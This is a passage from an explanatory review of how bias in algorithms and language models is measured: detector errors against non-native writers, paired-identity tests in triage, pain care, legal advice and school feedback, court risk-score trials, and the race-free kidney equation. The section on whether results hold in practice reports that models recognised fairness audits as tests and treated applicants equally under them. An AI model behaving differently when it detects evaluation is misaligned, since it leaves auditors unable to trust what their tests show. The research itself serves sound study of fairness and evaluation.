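The best-known result on AI-writing detectors is now mainly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays and on essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but almost none of the American ones. Many detectors at the time looked for predictable wording, which is common both in AI text and in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

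But that test used only 91 short essays, and later tests found no such gap. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors from a large sample of GRE essays, many by non-native writers. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against those writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported in 2023 that its false positive rate was a little over 1 percent for both native and non-native writers on essays of at least 300 words. However, Turnitin ran its own test, and Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on the kind of essay they had built them for. The results show that the bias is avoidable, but a school would still need to test its detector on writing like its students'.

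Even a detector with a low error rate that is equal across groups can flag honest students. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. About 10 honest students would then be among the 55 or so it flags. A school can't learn from a benchmark how many of its students cheat, or whether a teacher will treat a flag as proof or as a reason to talk to the student.

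## Changing only the person's identity: tests of language models

In a paired test, a researcher sends a language model the same case twice, changing only the person's name, stated race, sex, income or dialect, and compares the answers. If the changed detail shouldn't matter, a consistent difference is evidence of bias, whichever answer is better. Unlike a benchmark test, a paired test doesn't need correct answers, so researchers can use it for questions that have no agreed answer, such as how a teacher should word comments on an essay or how urgent a borderline medical case is.

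The method comes from studies of hiring. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that, when résumés were otherwise identical, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. The same kind of experiment is cheap to run on a language model. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, analyzed 58,080 answers and paid less than $15 for the commercial services they used.

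### Telling bias from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 invented emergency cases twice, once with a white patient and once with a Black patient, and asks whether to give a strong painkiller.

| Answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Yes for both patients | 96 |
| Yes only for the white patient | 15 |
| Yes only for the Black patient | 9 |
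| No for both patients | 80 |

The answer changed in 24 cases, or 12 percent. When the researcher sent the white patient's version again without changing anything, 22 answers still changed, so most of the 24 changes probably had nothing to do with race.

Random changes favor each group about equally often, so the net difference is the better measure of bias. Here it is six cases, or 3 percentage points, in favor of white patients. If each of the 24 changes were equally likely to favor either group, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about three times in ten. The 95 percent margin of error is 4.8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7.8 points in favor of white patients to 1.8 points in favor of Black patients. With 2,000 cases and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to 1.5 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

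Researchers who test many identities need a stricter threshold for statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 comparisons with no real difference will produce about five false positives.

Published studies often don't repeat the same prompt to measure how often the answer changes anyway. Young and Matthews cite audits of emergency triage in which between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers changed, depending on the model, when the patient's gender was changed. They also cite a study of clinical decisions in which six models changed between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of their answers when the prompt stayed the same. Without a repeat-prompt figure for the same model and task, it is hard to tell how many of the changes in the triage audits were due to gender.

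### Emergency patients

The best-known paired test in healthcare first appeared as a preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of an AI model. They gave nine other models 24 versions of each case, one with no identity label and 23 with a label such as "Black", "low-income" or "transgender woman". Each model answered four questions about every version, which produced 432,000 answers.

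The effects on urgency were small. With all the models combined, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an urgent rating than patients with no label. The models also recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income ones.

The effects on mental health referrals were much larger. Labeling a patient as homeless, gay, bisexual or transgender raised the chance that a model would recommend a mental health assessment by 2.5 to 32.2 percentage points. The average gap between labeled and unlabeled patients was 25 points for Qwen-2-72B and 2.2 points for the much smaller Gemma-2-9B.

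One case described a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but not when it mentioned neither sexual orientation nor gender identity. They also recommended one when it described the patient as heterosexual. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexual orientation at all in a case about back pain, which could affect the output as if it were relevant.

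An expanded version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 1,000 cases, half of them real, and 1.7 million model answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the main patterns were the same in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of comparisons. TechTarget reported that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as doctors would consider necessary.

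Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in all 500 cases, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups.

In 2026 researchers ran a smaller version of the test on OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily and that bases its answers on medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports that the tool's advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 labels. But the tool recommended mental health screening for 9 percent of patients with no label, 22 to 24 percent of transgender patients, 47 percent of Black transgender women and 78 to 87 percent of homeless patients.

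Some of that difference may be reasonable, since homeless people have higher rates of depression and a few screening questions can help. The case for calling it bias is stronger when the advice ignores the patient's complaint. In the 2024 study, two doctors reviewed cases where most of the models had changed their advice because of a label, and found no medical reason for an assessment. A referral can also do harm if it leads a doctor to treat a physical illness as a psychological one.

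Fairness tests can penalize sound medical reasoning. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points for bias because it mentioned a patient's African descent when diagnosing a kidney disease, even though the diagnosis and the reasoning were both appropriate.

### Pain and the patient's sex

Pain treatment is a useful test for bias because doctors in the United States have long given less of it to patients from racial minorities, and a model could learn this from medical text. In an earlier test, GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended significantly different treatment for different groups.

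Young and Matthews found little sign of this in newer models. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Their main test presented each of 50 clinician-written cases with eight combinations of race and sex, either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A looser correction, applied separately to each small set of results, left six significant differences, all in favor of Black patients. With reasoning on, for instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

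The result is more convincing for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On those 50 cases, no group's average pain rating differed from a white man's by more than 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. For opioid offers, gaps of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible in some comparisons. About half of the configurations offered opioids to nearly every white man, which left almost no room to favor him. The three commercial models were also small and dated from 2025.

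The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of its answers and another in 93 percent. A hospital that checked its model only for racial gaps could easily miss that the model was recommending too much medication for everyone.

The evidence on sex is less reassuring. According to the Financial Times' *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*, research at MIT found that GPT-4, Llama 3 and a medical model recommended a much lower level of care for women and told some of them to treat themselves at home. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which used 9,346 pairs of emergency cases, also found signs that some models gave women too low a priority, most clearly Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Young and Matthews, however, found no consistent difference between men and women in pain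 ratings. These studies used different models and asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

### Summaries of care records

Some hospitals and councils use language models to summarize long records. Bias is harder to notice in a summary than in a recommendation, because the reader may never look at the original records.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 real descriptions of older people's needs from a London council and made a copy of each with the person's sex swapped. Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. The summaries from Meta's Llama 3 did not differ significantly between men and women on any measure, but those from Google's Gemma did.

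| Number of uses in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Words about mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |

The overall difference in words about physical health was only about 5 percent, but some summaries differed in ways that could matter. One said that a man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". The models very rarely invented a diagnosis, so the differences came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's health problems.

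A social worker who reads that a man has a "complex medical history" might arrange help for him sooner, but the study didn't test this, and an in-person assessment could correct the first impression. Gemma and Llama 3 are 2024 models, and the original notes were short. Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other tasks, because another team found more gender bias in it when it summarized text based on Wikipedia.

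### Dialect in court and in legal advice

Stating a person's race may make a model respond with unusual caution, so researchers also use less direct cues. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in either standard American English or African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, without mentioning race. When asked to sentence hypothetical defendants for first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often if the defendant's statement was in African American English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

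Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to stop them from producing offensive text. Hofmann and colleagues found that this training made models less openly racist but didn't remove the effect of dialect. Removing a defendant's name and race from a police report may therefore not be enough to prevent bias if the report quotes the defendant.

The murder task is unlike any likely use of a chatbot in court, and the models are several generations old. Hofmann also helped lead a newer study of questions that ordinary users might ask, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. A typical legal question was whether an employer was breaking the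 law by not paying overtime. They signaled that the user was Black or white through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement.

Names and earlier conversations made little difference to the average answer. Dialect and stated race often changed it, but not always in the same direction. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues made it more likely to answer yes to Black users than to white users, and others made it less likely. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to answer yes to Black users, and the size of the gap depended on the cue.

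The researchers also measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue. With the same type of cue, the changes for Black and white users were almost perfectly correlated (0.98 out of a maximum of 1). When two different types of cue signaled the same race, the correlation was only 0.66. The models seemed to respond more to the type of cue than to the race it signaled.

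Results based on dialect are hard to interpret because rewriting a question in African American English changes its grammar as well as what it suggests about the speaker, and a model may understand the less familiar version less well. Giving users worse advice because of their dialect is unfair whatever the cause, but the remedy could depend on the cause. The legal advice test also doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would sentence defendants differently.

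### Feedback and discipline at school

In an early test by Warr, ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical student writing different scores depending on the student's race, social background and type of school, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025). More recent work looks at written comments, which may be what teachers are most likely to use these tools for.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four OpenAI and Meta models for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, sometimes adding a fact about the student. When the prompt said the student was Black, the models used more words such as "great" and "powerful" and fewer such as "evidence" and "unclear". When it said the student was Hispanic, their feedback focused more on correct English. White students got more criticism of their arguments, which is probably more useful than praise. Earlier research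 found that white teachers also tend to overpraise minority students and withhold criticism.

The researchers listed 20 words typical of feedback to each group. On average, words from the list for Black students made up 1.0 percent of the feedback when the prompt didn't describe the student, 1.4 percent when it described the student as white, and 2.9 percent when it described the student as Black. Mentioning race at all had some effect, since the figure rose even when the student was described as white.

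These numbers probably overstate the problem in classrooms. The researchers chose words that distinguished the groups and then measured those words in the same feedback, which inflates the difference somewhat. The prompt also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and gave the student's race as the only fact about them, which is close to asking the model to use it. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan.

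The results for gender also depend on the model. Du and Borchers (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, used another 600 essays and found that only the GPT and Llama models in their test responded to the student's stated gender. Those models tended to give girls more controlling feedback and to leave more of the choices to boys. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even the direction of bias can differ between versions of a model in tests of student selection.

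The nonprofit Common Sense Media asked AI tools from Google and MagicSchool for plans to deal with a disruptive student, changing only the student's name. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the plans were more punitive for students with Black-sounding names. Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the companies said they couldn't reproduce the result. The finding may have been partly noise, or the companies may have run a different test. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI to write such plans. A teacher who asks for a plan for one student has nothing to compare it with and would probably not notice this kind of bias.

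### Would the results hold in practice?

A model might behave well only because the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied this with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used invented job applications, loan applications and emergency cases, with names that suggested race and sex. The models always gave equal rankings to four applications that were identical except for the names. When later asked what the request had been for, the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Equal rankings in such an obvious test are little evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use.

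The researchers then disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications. The models described it as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and there was still no clear racial gap. In total, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The order of the list mattered at least as much as race, with the first candidate gaining about a tenth of a place. The disguised test could have missed a small racial gap in the emergency cases, where the results were less precise than in hiring.

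Names cause a different problem because they also suggest class, age and other traits. A researcher who compares Emily with Lakisha can't be sure that a gap is due to race. A single name can also skew the result. In the pain study, one small Google model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker, rather than the other, Todd Walsh. Using many names for each group reduces the effect of any one name, but it doesn't separate race from class.

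In real medical records, race is correlated with other details. Doctors' notes in Chicago described Black patients negatively far more often than white patients. Young and Matthews cite one study in which a single sentence of stigmatizing language made models recommend less aggressive treatment, and another in which psychiatric history, homelessness and drug use changed a patient's priority in harmful ways, but race did not. A model could therefore pass every test that changes only the patient's race and still recommend worse care for Black patients, because it responds to what earlier doctors wrote about them.

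Like benchmarks, invented cases leave out the person who checks the answer, and they often limit the model to a few fixed options. Real records make the test more realistic, but the person's identity is harder to swap in them. Rickman had to exclude notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because those notes wouldn't describe a comparable situation after the swap.

A hospital or school that runs its own test will also need to repeat it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can change how it runs a model, or replace the model but keep its name, and that an outsider can't tell from the answers alone which has happened.

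## Trials and before-and-after studies of officials using the tools

A fair score doesn't guarantee fair decisions, because officials can ignore it or follow it more often for some people than for others. Suppose a court's tool rates 600 Greens and 600 Blues as low risk, and the ratings are equally reliable for both groups. Before the court had the tool, its judges released 300 of these people from each group. With the tool, they release 480 of the Blues and 360 of the Greens. Both groups are better off and the ratings are equally reliable, but the judges now release 120 more Blues than Greens.

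To find this, researchers have to compare decisions made with the tool to similar decisions made without it, because an audit of the scores would miss it.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomized trial of an algorithmic risk score in real court hearings tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the judge saw the scores and a recommendation based on them only in randomly selected cases. In every case, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without paying a deposit.

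In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. The table is calculated from their counts.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge agreed with the tool | 70% | 76% |
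| Judge gave a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges' decisions matched the tool's advice 70 percent of the time even when they couldn't see it, so most of the agreement didn't come from following the advice. Seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. It moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

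The trial could also test whether judges made fewer mistakes, even though nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond (the problem of selective labels). Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases, and judges give 750 signature bonds in each. Without the score, 150 of those 750 people commit misconduct and 600 don't. With the score, 130 do and 620 don't. Because the trial assigns cases at random, the total number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, X, should be about the same in both halves. Judges without the score impose unnecessary cash bail on X − 600 people, and judges with it on X − 620. Whatever X is, the score prevented 20 unnecessary cash bails and 20 cases of misconduct.

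In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found none when they looked separately at white defendants, non-white defendants, men and women. The estimates for the whole sample were fairly precise, but women made up only 21 percent of the cases, so the trial could more easily have missed an effect on them.

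The researchers then asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. The tool never decided alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even at the end of the range most favorable to the tool, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. For white defendants and for women, the difference wasn't statistically significant when the outcome was a missed court date or any new crime.

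Whether this makes the tool worse depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. The researchers tried every weighting from a hundredth to 100 times for how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a wrongful signature bond, and none made the tool clearly better than the judges. Llama 3, a language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts about each defendant.

The tool's recommendations may be harsh because of the table they depend on, rather than a flaw in its scores. The table reflects how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and a more lenient one would produce fewer recommendations of cash bail. Even so, the trial shows that this county's judges had good reason not to follow the recommendations automatically.

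The trial's findings are limited because the data were interim and came from a single county. The same judges also handled cases with and without the score, so anything they learned from it could have affected their decisions in cases without it and made the tool's effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges, based on the Dane County data, to examine how judges' biases could distort the effect measured in such a trial.

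### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky had been calculating risk scores for defendants for decades when it changed its bail law in June 2011. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version then in use, which added up points for 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a past felony conviction added 1. Defendants with 0 to 5 points were rated low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate, and those with 14 or more high. Judges saw the risk level but not the number of points.

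Just before the change, about 90 percent of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. The new law recommended no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so researchers could use them as a comparison group. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50 percent in the two lower groups but did not rise for high-risk defendants. If something else had made judges more lenient that summer, high-risk defendants would probably have benefited too.

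The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Judges also became more lenient toward people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low ratings they would have expected. Albright thinks the recommendation had this effect because judges could share the blame with whoever had written it if a released defendant committed a crime.

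White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In an earlier stage of this research, covering about 142,000 cases, the recommendation raised the share of white defendants who got lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants by 9.4 points. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate ratings were treated similarly. Afterwards, white defendants with those ratings were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

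Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average. If judges had always followed the tool's recommendations for lenient bail and imposed money bail on everyone else, white defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used the tool.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from judges following the advice for their white defendants and ignoring it for their Black ones. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their decisions less, for defendants of every race. Training judges to treat the defendants in front of them alike would therefore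 not have fixed most of the inequality across the state.

The reform also reduced pretrial detention less than the rise in lenient bail suggests. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37. Some defendants who avoided money bail because of the law would probably have paid it and been released anyway. Megan Stevenson, the first researcher to study the reform, also found that its effect on bail shrank as judges returned to their old habits.

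### Virginia's sentencing tool

In the early 2000s Virginia introduced a score meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores were just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still incarcerated more than half of the people recommended for an alternative.

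Judges gave alternative sentences to low-risk offenders at different rates, from about 20 percent for the strictest to nearly 70 percent for the most lenient, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

The tool didn't reduce overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this change reduced crime, though it should have if it put more of the riskiest people in prison. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

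Age is an important part of the explanation. The Equal Justice Initiative notes that being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated five or more times. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less responsible for what they do, so they often overruled the tool. Defendants under 23 still became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones, and their sentences became 12 percent longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent.

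Judges were more likely to use this discretion to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. Across the state, racial disparities didn't detectably change, although the data can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same scores.

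A later study by Yi-Jen Ho found a similar pattern in more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drugs, fraud and larceny. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that judges treated Black and white defendants about equally harshly based on their scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges more often refused it to Black defendants, whose jail terms were about a month longer than those of similar white defendants. The recommendations did narrow the gap between men and women, whom judges had sentenced more leniently.

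Ho's conclusion that following the advice reduces reoffending is less convincing. About 14 percent of people reoffended when judges accepted a recommended alternative, compared with about 26 percent when judges incarcerated them instead. Judges may have rejected the advice in cases that worried them, which would produce the same difference even if jail had no effect. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by comparing people close to the cutoff for recommending an alternative, and they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

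Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, with the opposite aim. It allowed longer sentences for high-risk people and never recommended shorter ones for anyone, yet sentences fell, possibly because a low score protected judges from blame for leniency, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

### What other studies of courts add

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two reviews of earlier research. In one of them, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). If 40 percent of people would be incarcerated without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies about 30 percent with one. If 30 percent would reoffend without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.85 implies about 27 percent with one.

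The reviewers rated the evidence for these gains as weak and judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool often changes other things at the same time, as Kentucky did, and a simple before-and-after comparison includes the effects of those changes in the tool's estimated effect. In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools had made racial or ethnic disparities worse, but they also found few high-quality studies, so the result is only weakly reassuring.

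Experiments can isolate the effect of a score, though they usually use invented cases. In one by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, summarized in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, judges who received risk information gave harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. Ordinary people in laboratory studies mostly stuck to their own judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one study in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions only 7 percent of the time. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, advice made people more accurate, but they remained much less accurate than the algorithm alone.

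Critics have often worried that judges would defer to a computer without thinking. The evidence from real courts points more toward judges ignoring it.

### Early warnings and course placement

Schools use early warning systems to flag students for problems such as poor attendance or failed courses, then try to help them. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) tested one such system in 73 schools, 37 of which were randomly assigned to use it. After a year, 21 percent of students in the 37 schools had failed a course, compared with 26 percent in the others. Chronic absence was also lower. The American Institutes for Research's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* reports no detectable effect on suspensions, grade averages or credits earned. The schools found the system time-consuming, and most had only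 partly implemented it.

This is better evidence of a benefit than the Wisconsin dropout study, where the estimated effect of a high-risk label could have been zero. But the 73 schools received guidance and support as well as warnings. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a more intensive package in a 41-school trial of ninth graders. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, each school in the program got a half-time facilitator with a background in education or social work, who helped staff plan what to do for each student. Trials like these test the warning and the extra help together. They can't show whether the system is fair unless researchers compare its effects on different groups, since a lower average failure rate could come mostly from gains among students who were already better off.

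Many American colleges use a test to decide which new students must take remedial classes, which cost money but don't count toward a degree. In an experiment at seven colleges, Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez placed some students with the usual test and others with an algorithm that combined several measures, including high school grades. The algorithm put substantially more students directly into college-level courses, and pass rates in those courses didn't fall. Gaps between demographic groups in placement and remedial classes generally, but not always, narrowed.

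The algorithm's advantage over a single test probably had more chance to affect outcomes here than in court, because the algorithm determined the placement instead of advising an official who had already formed an opinion.

### Eye tests for people with diabetes

Hospitals often introduce a tool at some clinics before others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. In 2020 Johns Hopkins Medicine began using software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, without a specialist. Huang and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on annual eye testing among more than 17,000 adults with diabetes. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients tested rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the software than at clinics that didn't. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others.

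A group with low testing rates may have gained so much because patients who can have the test during an ordinary clinic visit don't need a separate appointment with an eye doctor. However, the clinics weren't chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted care during the same period. The study also measured only testing rates, not whether patients kept their sight.

### Why courts gained less than simulations predicted

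The New York simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut pretrial crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people. The studies of Dane County, Kentucky and Virginia found no improvement close to that size. One reason is that the algorithm made the decisions in the simulations, while real judges often overruled the algorithms they were given.

Better compliance might not have closed the gap. In Dane County, the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judges. In Virginia, full compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people, according to the published version of the study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024). A simulation that counts only crime may also overstate how many mistakes judges made when they spared high-risk young people, in which case an algorithm has less to correct.

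Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. A better tool might still achieve more, since the New York algorithm was more sophisticated than the point systems in these courts, but nobody has shown this in a courtroom.

Ben Green argues that an algorithm should be judged mainly by its effects in practice rather than by its accuracy or its score on a fairness measure. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he describes a project in Memphis that predicted which properties the city should repair or demolish. The city couldn't afford to act on the predictions, and the website his team had built soon stopped working. Similarly, a dropout warning is useless to a school that has no help to offer.

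Green's standard seems right for deciding whether to keep a tool, but an institution also needs to know why the tool had the effect it did. In Kentucky, most of the racial gap came from differences between judges, though the statewide results alone could suggest that judges were favoring the white defendants in their own courtrooms. To narrow the gap, the state would have needed to persuade the judges who saw the most Black defendants to follow the recommendation more often for everyone.

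## What happened when race was removed, masked or balanced

An institution can also change the score or the information its officials see. Hospitals have taken race out of medical formulas, California now hides race from prosecutors, and researchers have forced prediction models to treat groups more equally. So far, only the medical changes have clearly affected large numbers of people.

### The kidney equation

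Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Muscles produce creatinine, and the first widely used equation, from 1999, raised the estimate for Black patients on the theory that they have more muscle on average. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call this theory a misconception that led doctors to overestimate Black patients' kidney function for decades.

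The 2009 version of the equation was:

estimate = 141 × min(C/k, 1)^a × max(C/k, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

C is the creatinine level, and k and a are constants that differ between men and women. In advanced kidney disease, C is well above k, so the "min" term equals 1 and the "max" term lowers the estimate as creatinine rises. The last factor raises every Black patient's result by 15.9 percent.

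American patients start building up time on the transplant waiting list when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, or when they start dialysis. Those who have waited longer get priority for kidneys from deceased donors. The race adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, which missed the cutoff. By the time a Black patient's adjusted estimate fell to 20, a patient of any other race with the same blood test would have had an estimate of 17.3.

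In September 2021 a task force set up by two American kidney organizations called for hospitals to switch immediately to a new kidney function equation without race, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. The equation's developers refitted the whole equation without race instead of just deleting the race factor, so results fell for Black patients and rose slightly for everyone else. A 50-year-old man whose old result was 18, or 20.9 if he was Black, now gets about 19.

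The developers, Inker and colleagues (2021), checked both equations against direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The table gives the median error in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

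The new equation is about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but its errors now lead to earlier treatment. It is less accurate for everyone else, and doctors may now recognize their kidney disease a little later. An equation that also uses a second blood marker, cystatin C, has smaller differences in error between the groups.

### Giving back waiting time

From July 2022, the US transplant network required hospitals to estimate kidney function without using race. At first the rule applied only to new registrations and didn't help Black patients already on the list, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. In January 2023 the network gave hospitals a year to find listed patients whose waiting time should have started earlier. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had received credit for additional waiting time, two years on average, according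 to figures that the United Network for Organ Sharing gave the Associated Press.

Obayemi and colleagues studied this process at the largest transplant center in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients who were candidates for a correction, 109 received one. The median gain was 1.7 years, though a few very large corrections raised the average to 2.7. Another 104 patients got no correction because the hospital couldn't find a blood test showing they qualified. The rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Two other hospitals reported success rates of 26 and 54 percent, so a patient's chances may depend a lot on the hospital and its records.

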